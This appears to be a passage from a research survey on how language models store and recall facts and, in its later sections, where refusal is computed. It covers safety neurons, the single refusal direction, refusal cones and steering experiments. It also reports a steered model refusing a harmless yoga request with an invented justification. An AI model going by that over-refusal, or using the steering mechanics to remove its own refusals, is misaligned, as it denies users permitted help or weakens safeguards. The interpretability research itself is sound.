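A simple count illustrates the condition. If there are $R$ phrases, each fact appears with $K$ of them chosen at random, and fine-tuning uses $N$ facts, the expected share of phrases covered is

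$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{R}\right)^N$$

If there are 100 possible phrases and 10 facts, fine-tuning covers about 10 per cent of the phrases when each fact appears with one phrase, and about 40 per cent when each appears with five. With 100 facts and five phrases each, it covers more than 99 per cent. In the theory, the error becomes exponentially small once coverage is sufficient, but facts can remain inaccessible if the number of facts times the number of phrases per fact ($N \times K$) is not clearly larger than the total number of phrases ($R$). Experiments with GPT-2 and a small Llama model followed the predicted trends.

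Poor coverage of phrasings probably doesn't explain the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li observed. They used about 50 phrasings for each attribute and fine-tuned on 50,000 people, which should have covered every phrasing many times. But their biographies let the model link one attribute to another, which is impossible in Xu and Chen's data because each sentence contains a single fact. A stored fact can therefore be hard to retrieve for at least two reasons.

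### Building on facts the model already knows

Allen-Zhu and Li's probe results concern facts about invented people. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), Mehri and Schütze tested real facts in eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took 70 relations, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then taught the models the animals for some places as details from a novel. If a model learns that the animal for Paris is the crab, it can work out the animal for Munich only by using what it already knows about the two cities.

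Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's activations at the subject's name. Across relations, the probe's accuracy correlated strongly with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects (0.87 to 0.92). The original model's ability to recall the answers was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74). The probe's advantage remained after adjusting for recall, the number of answers and subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of web text.

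The probe and the fine-tuned model both learn from some subjects and must then classify others, so a fairly strong correlation is to be expected. But the probe also helped predict individual mistakes. When a fine-tuned model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia", which the zebra stood for, and checked whether the probe had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5 per cent of such errors, compared with 8.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled the errors between subjects. For the original model's top three answers, the figures were 11.5 and 7.3 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build on the same structure that the probe reads, although an experiment that changed this structure directly would provide stronger evidence.

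### Early and late layers support different inferences

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied where fine-tuning stores a new fact. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on invented facts that it could combine with facts it had already learned. After training on the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model could answer that people in his city speak Japanese. With a second data set, they trained it on the fact that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and tested whether it could name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

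To answer the language question, the model must first use the new fact to get from John Doe to Tokyo. For the temple question, it must first recall that the temple is in Tokyo, then use the new fact. Feng and colleagues froze some of the model's 32 layers during fine-tuning and measured how the right answer ranked among the candidates. A rank of 0 is perfect, and the average rank without fine-tuning was about 9.

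| Layers frozen | New fact itself | Language question | Temple question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

Storing a fact in the early and middle layers lets the model use it as the first step of an inference, while storing it in the late layers lets the model use it as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning stores it in both places. The model could recall the new fact perfectly in every case, so a recall test alone would not have shown these differences. The results depended on the learning rate, and Feng and colleagues report results for the rates at which these inferences worked most reliably.

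Feng and colleagues also tested how a model learns to draw such inferences. They assigned an animal to each city, such as the tiger to Tokyo, and made up two verbs, so that if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, he "wug" the tiger. When the model learned the "dax" statements before the "wug" statements, or both together, it could later infer the right animal for new people. It did much worse when it learned them in the reverse order, even though it had learned the training statements equally well. They conclude that a model learns to extract a fact when it is trained on a consequence of something it has already learned. Order had the same effect in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models.

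In another test, they trained a copy of the model on different "dax" statements, then added the weight changes from the original model's training on the "wug" statements. The average rank the copy gave the correct animals improved from 9.1 to 1.1. The weights that store a fact can therefore be at least partly separate from those used to extract it.

### Why the first lookup has to come early enough

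Combining two new facts is much harder. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. This is a two-hop question, and Hay is the bridge between the two facts.

If the model has to answer immediately, information passes through the layers only once. Suppose one fact is stored in layer 10 and the other in layer 20.

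| Layer | Marriage in layer 10, birthplace in layer 20 | Birthplace in layer 10, marriage in layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finds Hay | Cannot look up Hay's birthplace, because the model has not found Hay yet |
| 20 | Uses Hay to find Showing | Finds Hay, but no later layer stores the birthplace |

Writing out the intermediate step solves the problem, because "Hay" then becomes part of the text and passes through every layer again.

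Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two versions of GPT-4o on 30 phrasings of each fact, along with two-hop examples about other people. The models recalled the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could reason step by step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Layer order alone would not explain accuracy this low, because if facts were stored in random layers, the first fact would come before the second in about half of the pairs.

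To test this, Balesni and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 store the facts in the right order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on two-hop examples. They went through the three stages twice, but the model still failed. The test isn't perfect, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, and the last stage could have changed where they were stored. Still, storing facts in the right order does not seem to be enough.

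The models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document. Llama 3 also had some success when one of the facts came from pre-training. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 such data sets, it answered about 20 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, compared with about 65 per cent when asked about the second fact alone.

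### What the second lookup reads

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents Hay differently when it is about to write the name than when it reads the name in a question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for a similar mismatch in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. Even when the model knew the second fact, it could answer new two-hop questions only if it had practised using that fact as the second step of other questions.

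For a simple question such as where Hay was born, the model had found the answer by about layer 5, and the remaining layers did little more than convert it into output. In a two-hop question, those later layers must look up the second fact, which simple questions never train them to do. Zhang and colleagues improved the results by training the upper layers to look up facts starting from internal representations. Sharing weights between the bottom four and top four layers also worked, because the second lookup could then use the same weights as the first.

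Large models fail in a related way on real data. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six Qwen and Llama models facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models memorised at least 97 per cent of the facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that linked two of them. The researchers then copied the activations at the starting entity's name from one layer to another within the same model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Making that choice required knowing the right answer, so a user could not achieve these gains in practice. But copying added no outside information, so the model must already have contained useful information where its later steps could not use it.

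*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) examined the bridge entity, which links the steps of a question, mostly by changing facts the models had already learned. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of her country. Shi compared the activations at the phrase for "her country" with the original model's activations for "Japan" and for the name of her old country. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, they were closer to those for the new entity than the old one in 23 per cent of questions before fine-tuning, and in only 38 per cent afterwards. The model could state the new fact, but its later steps often still used the old entity.

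Replacing the activations at the bridge with those for the new entity raised accuracy from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. This is good causal evidence that the second lookup still works and that the bridge is the main problem. Shi therefore added a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h(\text{her country}) - h_0(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_0(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}$$

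Here $h$ is a layer's activation during fine-tuning and $h_0$ is the same layer's activation in the original model. The term is small when the model represents "her country" as it originally represented "Japan". A second term keeps the representations of other people's countries unchanged. Shi also tested a training method by Dai and colleagues, which makes activations in the middle layers resemble those in later layers at the name of the starting entity.

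| Two-hop questions answered correctly | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Dai and colleagues had reported that their method improved accuracy in all four models they tested, so its benefit may depend on the data or the training settings. Shi's method also raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17 to 49 per cent on questions about invented people linked to real entities, where the model had no old fact about the person to fall back on. This improvement suggests that the problem is broader than leftover old facts, but these tests do not cover questions such as the one about Russ, where both facts are new.

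### Losing old facts and inventing answers

Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the people from pre-training collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies from pre-training helped the model recover some of what it had lost, but did not prevent the initial drop.

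The model's attention patterns hardly changed, so Zucchet and colleagues looked to the MLP layers instead. As an illustration, suppose training corrects the answer for a new person by changing the vectors that the neurons write. If $a_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{old}}$ list how strongly the neurons fire for the new person and for someone the model already knew, the same correction changes the output for the known person by

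$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = \eta\,(a_{\text{old}} \cdot a_{\text{new}})\,e$$

where $e$ is the correction needed and $\eta$ is the step size. If each list has length one and their product is 0.5, the output for the known person moves half as far towards the new person's answer. A tiny MLP network without any attention reproduced the main pattern of forgetting. This supports the explanation, but Zucchet and colleagues did not trace the damage to particular neurons in the full model.

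Hallucination makes the loss of old knowledge worse because fine-tuning first has to undo the model's false confidence about unfamiliar people, and old knowledge deteriorates while this happens. Further training on a subset of the people in the original training data did not cause the same damage.

Fine-tuning can encourage wrong answers even when it adds no new facts. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that models answered factual questions less accurately after fine-tuning on little-known facts than on well-known ones, although all the facts had appeared in pre-training. The paper explains that when a model has stored a fact only weakly, training on it can teach the model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer. The model may then do the same for subjects it knows well. The stored facts can survive this, whereas the forgetting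 that Zucchet and colleagues observed seems to damage the stored associations.

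## What post-training changes in factual knowledge

Developers use post-training mainly to change how a model responds, but it adjusts the weights that store the model's facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions to see whether this changes where the facts are stored.

### Patching true and false statements

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues examined three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: the base model, the developer's instruct version, which had gone through all of post-training, and a version with SFT only. Other groups had made the SFT versions from the same base models, so they are not an intermediate stage of the instruct versions.

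The models saw four examples with answers, then judged whether new statements were true. To find which activations affected their judgments, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", but replaced the residual stream at one layer and token with the vector from a true statement about a different subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France".

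The score for that layer and token is

$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

In an invented example, patching raises the probability of "TRUE" from 10 to 80 per cent and lowers that of "FALSE" from 90 to 20 per cent, so the score rises from −2.2 to 1.4. Averaging the score over many pairs of statements gives a map with one value for each layer and token position.

Patching had the strongest effects at the subject, the object and the last token in both base and post-trained models. Du and colleagues mapped these effects for seven data sets covering cities, number comparisons, Spanish words and facts taken from the SFT data. For Llama, the base model's maps had correlations of about 0.98 or higher with those of both post-trained versions. For Mistral, the correlations were about 0.97 or higher, except for one of −0.08. The SFT version did so badly on that task that it usually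 called false statements true, so patching could not show where the relevant information was. For Llama-2-13B, the correlations were about 0.99 on three data sets.

Du and colleagues then copied activations from one model into another. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. The table shows the largest differences, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the resulting maps for Llama and the receiving model's own map at the subject and object.

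| Statements | Base to instruct | Instruct to base |
|---|---|---|
| City is in country | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| City is not in country | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Number is larger | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Number is smaller | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Spanish word means | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Spanish word does not mean | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Facts from the SFT data | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For plain statements about cities, copying worked equally well in both directions. The two directions differed most for negations and number comparisons, which require more than recalling a fact. Some of the new representations may therefore concern how the model judges a statement rather than the fact itself. The pattern was less regular in Mistral, where activations for "larger than" statements transferred better from the instruct model to the base model than the reverse.

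### What the maps can miss

High correlations between the maps don't rule out changes in storage. Before comparing two maps, Du and colleagues divided each map's range of values into 20 equal steps and set the lower ten to zero. If values in both maps ran from 0 to 20, and post-training raised the value at one place from 1 to 9, both maps would show zero there. The comparison therefore covers only the strongest effects. Because each map has its own range, it also misses any change that weakens all effects equally.

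Some of the agreement follows from the experiment's design. The two statements differ only in the subject, so patching the subject in the earliest layers is close to swapping the city's name, and patching the last token in the final layers is close to swapping the answer. Any model that can do the task should show strong effects in both places. The informative result is the depth at which information moves from the subject to the last token. Single values in the Llama maps differed by up to 0.5, so small shifts in that depth are possible.

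The maps also describe activations, not weights. Two models could produce the same useful vector at layer 10 with different MLP neurons, and their maps would look the same. Copying base activations into post-trained models works, and this is stronger evidence of continuity than the maps. It shows that the later layers can still use the old representations, though it doesn't show which weights produce those representations.

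Changing the task made little difference to the comparison. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use different components to answer a true-or-false question and to complete a sentence, so a map for one format might not apply to the other. Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with sentence completion for cities and Spanish words, and the correlations were 0.99 or higher. However, all the facts were simple, and even those from the SFT data included familiar ones, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. The results are good evidence that post-training hardly changes how a model retrieves well-known facts, but they provide little evidence about obscure facts or facts that a model first learns in post-training.

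### Truth and confidence

Du and colleagues also tested whether post-training changes how a model represents truth in general. As a probe, they used the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements, training it on five data sets and testing it on a sixth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probe classified the post-trained models' activations almost as well as their own probes did, and sometimes better. The differences were all under four percentage points.

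The probe transferred less well in Llama-2-13B. On a set of varied scientific facts, the instruct model's own probe was 79 per cent accurate, but the base model's probe was only 63 per cent accurate. The direction may not have changed much. This kind of probe has a fixed cut-off, so a general shift in the activations could also lower accuracy by pushing statements to the wrong side of it.

An intervention supports this explanation. Adding or subtracting the truth direction in a model's activations can switch its answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The base model's direction switched the instruct model's answers about as well as the instruct model's own direction did, including on the scientific facts in Llama-2-13B. This is good causal evidence that the two models share a general signal for truth. Post-training changed refusal directions much more, as a later section covers.

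Post-trained models also differ from base models in how confident they are in their answers. One possible cause is a change in entropy neurons, neurons in the last MLP layer that scale the scores of all tokens without changing their order. For example, halving scores of 4, 2 and 0 lowers the top token's probability from 87 to 67 per cent. Du and colleagues identified these neurons by taking the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, then choosing the ten that favoured particular tokens least.

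Base and post-trained models shared at least eight of these ten neurons, with very similar weights. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But they compared only the neurons' weights, which doesn't rule out a change in how much the model uses these neurons. A neuron with unchanged output weights can still fire more strongly after post-training.

### Neurons and features that persist

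Studies of units smaller than layers also suggest continuity. Nearly all the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B survived instruction tuning. Du and colleagues also cite a 2024 forum post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, which found that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model can reconstruct the instruct model's activations. Post-training therefore seems to leave much of the base model's set of features usable.

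Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that post-training adds. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once. Leaving out constant terms, it rebuilds the two models' activations as

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

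Each feature $j$ has one activation $f_j$, shared by both models, and a separate output vector $d_j$ for each model. If the base model's vector is almost zero in length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

A standard crosscoder produced 3,176 such features, but most of them were not specific to the chat model. The penalty that keeps features sparse can shrink the base model's vector to zero even when the feature is weakly present in the base model. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with a "chat-only" feature in the chat model and other features in the base model. Minder and colleagues detected both problems by testing how much a scaled copy of each "chat-only" feature would help rebuild the base model's activations. They largely avoided both by using a crosscoder that has no such penalty and instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

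The remaining chat-only features mostly concerned conversation. Some activated on questions about the model's own experiences, others on jokes, requests for a summary or different reasons to refuse. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the tokens that mark the boundaries between speakers' turns. One feature activated when the user said something false. Recognising a false statement requires factual knowledge, so post-training may have connected knowledge the model already had to a new kind of response.

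Minder and colleagues tested whether the features matter by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with only 6 per cent for the other half.

This is only indirect evidence about facts, because facts that survive post-training would show up mainly in the shared features, which Minder and colleagues hardly examined. They studied only the middle layer of small models, and their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct also contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the features did.

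### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

If post-training leaves most facts in place, it could still change how well a model retrieves them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report that models have plenty of room to improve at retrieval. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to where the fact appears, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions without the article, two asking for the club and two for the band. To pass a test, a model had to be right in more than half of its gradable answers.

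GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded and 85 per cent of the popular ones.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests but knows it only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test would be counted as encoding 99 per cent of the facts but knowing only 66 per cent. Failures on the same fact probably tend to occur together, which would make this effect smaller. The article may also have given clues to some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude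 facts that a model could guess.

Their results on reasoning are more informative, because the four questions were the same with and without it. In models trained to reason, thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent for facts that were not encoded. Reasoning seems to help mainly with facts the model has already stored. All these comparisons were within post-trained models, so they don't show how much of this ability comes from post-training.

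### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

A question such as who played first at the Boardwalk does not need to be broken into steps, so it is not obvious why reasoning would help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions and measured how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. Reasoning improved the results at every number of attempts, and the gain was often larger with many attempts, so reasoning did more than make already likely answers slightly more likely. Questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

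The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to match its length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Reasoning with only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

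Even meaningless text helped, probably because it gave the model more computation before answering. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens did not help further, and filler never fully matched normal reasoning when the model had many attempts.

The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed it the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts, and clearly more than filler of similar length did. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but succeeded after listing the first nine. This may help explain why Elhelo and colleagues found that switching off a format's usual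 components did less damage when the model reasoned first.

Recalling related facts can also mislead the model. On EntityQuestions, 71 per cent of answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 32 per cent when at least one was wrong. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to more mistakes in both the recalled facts and the answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. The last row of the table shows the estimated gain from keeping only attempts whose reasoning contained facts, all of them correct.

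### Training a model to recall better

These experiments changed what a finished model did before answering. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, instead tested whether more post-training could improve recall. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, with reinforcement learning on trivia questions. The model made eight attempts at each question and received a reward $r_k$ for attempt $k$, which was highest for an exact answer. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

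$$A_k = r_k - \text{average reward of the eight attempts}$$

Ignoring half-marks and a small formatting penalty, the average score is 0.25 if two of the eight attempts are right. The right attempts then have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This training therefore mostly strengthens answers the model can already produce sometimes, which makes it a fairly good test of access.

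For comparison, Ma and Hewitt also trained a copy with SFT on the original model's correct answers and the reasoning behind them. The table shows the percentage of new questions each version answered correctly.

| Test | Original model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

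Reinforcement learning improved recall most on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. The gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA were smaller but statistically significant, and the change on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement on TriviaQA may therefore be specific to that kind of question. Scores that require exact wording rose much more, from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent on TriviaQA, partly because the model learned to give short answers in the expected form.

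It is less clear that the model learned to search its memory better. Ma and Hewitt found that after training, its reasoning was slightly longer on average but did not look consistently better, and that it often reached the right answer sooner. When they asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered two wrong authors and chose one, while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling at once. Training may have made some facts easier to recall directly, without improving the reasoning that leads to them. Testing the trained model with its reasoning switched off would help distinguish easier recall from better reasoning.

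## Where harm recognition and refusal are located

Post-training also teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Recognising harm and refusing could depend on different parts of the network. Researchers have looked for these parts in open chat models that were already aligned, most of which had 2 to 14 billion parameters. They have proposed MLP neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in activation space as candidates.

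### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the MLP neurons whose activations change most in safety training. They made two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, one with SFT on general conversations and one with the same SFT followed by DPO to prefer harmless answers. Both rounds of training adjusted only a scaling factor for each neuron's activation, so each neuron kept the same reading and writing vectors and was easy to compare between versions.

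The researchers ran both versions on the same 200 prompts, followed by the answers that the SFT version had written. Each neuron's change score is the typical difference between its two activations:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{SFT}}(t) - a_i^{\text{DPO}}(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$, and $T$ is about 40,000 tokens. Most neurons barely changed. Only 876 of the roughly 350,000 in Llama 2 had a score above 0.1.

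To test whether these neurons affect safety, Chen and colleagues adapted activation patching to whole answers. Before the SFT version wrote each token, they replaced the activations of the highest-scoring neurons with those of the DPO version on the same text. A separate model rated how safe the finished answers were. Patching 20,000 neurons, about 3 to 6 per cent of the total, restored more than 90 per cent of the DPO version's safety performance. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

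The result looks slightly weaker when measured as a share of the improvement from DPO. The neurons restored all of that improvement in Llama 2, 97 per cent in Mistral and 81 per cent in Gemma. On a second set of harmful prompts, they restored 71 to 82 per cent, which is still a large effect for so few neurons.

The experiment is weaker evidence of where safety is computed. Training could adjust only MLP neurons, not the weights of any attention head. The copied activations also depend on everything the safer model computed in earlier layers, so the neurons may pass on a result computed by other components. The neurons were mostly in the deeper layers of Llama 2 and Mistral, but in the first and last layers of Gemma.

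Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with models they had trained to be helpful instead of harmless. The neurons that changed most were largely the same, whereas training on reasoning or information extraction gave quite different rankings. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. Copying the helpful model's activations on these neurons into the harmless model made it more helpful but less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest this is why safety training often makes models less helpful. The overlap also suggests that many "safety neurons" control how a model responds to requests in general.

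### Whether different searches find the same region

If a model has a fixed safety region, searches with different harmful prompts should find it each time. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with four published search methods in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* The methods look for individual weights, neurons, layers, or weights in the small add-on matrices that some fine-tuning methods train. They ran each method on ten sets of prompts and measured overlap as the number of units found with all ten sets divided by the number found with at least one.

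The weight and neuron methods scored between 0.28 and 0.72. The add-on weights scored 0.39 in Llama 3 and 0.01 in Mistral. The researchers could not reproduce the published result for layers. They conclude that current methods do not reliably find a safety region independent of the data.

However, this measure is strict, so regions can share most of their neurons and still get only a moderate score. Suppose each of ten searches finds 100 neurons, of which 80 appear in every search and 20 appear in no other search. The overlap is then 80/(80 + 10 × 20), or 0.29.

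In a second test, Li and colleagues removed the neurons that also scored highly on harmless instructions, and the overlap for the neuron method fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. Much of the stable core therefore seems to help the model process any request, which fits the overlap with helpfulness that Chen and colleagues found.

Despite such doubts, Liang, Wang and Wang later assumed in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) that a small set of MLP neurons can influence safety effectively. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, they selected a set of neurons for each of eight languages, choosing those whose activations differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. The sets overlapped less for languages with little training data. Amplifying the English neurons also reduced harmful answers in other languages, though by varying amounts. This supports the assumption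 that these neurons influence safety, but doesn't show that safety depends on them alone.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* looked for a direction in the residual stream rather than for individual neurons. It computed a difference-in-means direction, the mean activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the mean on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that a chat model's template adds after the user's request. It then used separate prompts to choose the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and the fewest side effects.

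"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that in each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, one direction in the activations had a strong causal influence on refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful. The direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the model then wrote a plausible reason.

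The experiments show that one direction can control refusal, but not that it is the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ that influence refusal both individually and in combination:

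$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

All the directions $r$ of this form make up a cone. With two perpendicular directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and any direction within it should influence refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the directions had weak effects as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

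Two perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. For example, a later layer might detect the first direction and write the second, so that suppressing the first also weakens the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found interactions of this kind. They therefore called two directions $u$ and $v$ independent only if suppressing either one leaves the activations equally well aligned with the other at every layer:

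$$\cos(h_\ell^{\text{without } u}, v) = \cos(h_\ell, v), \qquad \cos(h_\ell^{\text{without } v}, u) = \cos(h_\ell, u)$$

Even with this stricter condition, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that influence refusal, though each additional one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several at once had more effect than intervening on one, which is good evidence that they involve more than one mechanism. But a gradient search finds directions that affect refusal when researchers change them, and the model may not rely on all of them in ordinary use. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have limited the mechanisms they could find.

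### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for example because a question is incomplete or asks about the model's body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular.

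They then added each direction to the activations on 100 prompts that call for a refusal and 100 harmless ones. They had chosen the prompts so that each model initially refused half of each group. The table shows the percentage of each group refused afterwards, with the harmless prompts second.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
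| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control that makes the model refuse more of everything, and that they differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. The results mostly fit this conclusion, but the models often refused nearly every prompt, so any differences in the directions' strength would have been hard to see. The direction for incomplete requests also had almost no effect in Qwen.

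Features found with a sparse autoencoder may explain why such different directions have similar effects. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, while others were active in only one or a few. The directions could be different mixtures of these features, with enough in common to trigger a refusal. This would reconcile much of the evidence for one direction with the evidence for several.

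### Recognising harm without refusing

The refusal direction is found by comparing harmful prompts, which the model usually refuses, with harmless prompts, which it usually answers, so the two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal. To separate these, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful prompts that Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models answered and harmless prompts that they refused. They compared the activations on these exceptions with those on refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts, at two token positions.

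| Prompt | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the template, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful prompts | Answered prompts |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless prompts | Refused prompts |

The activations reflect harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues took one direction from each position. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

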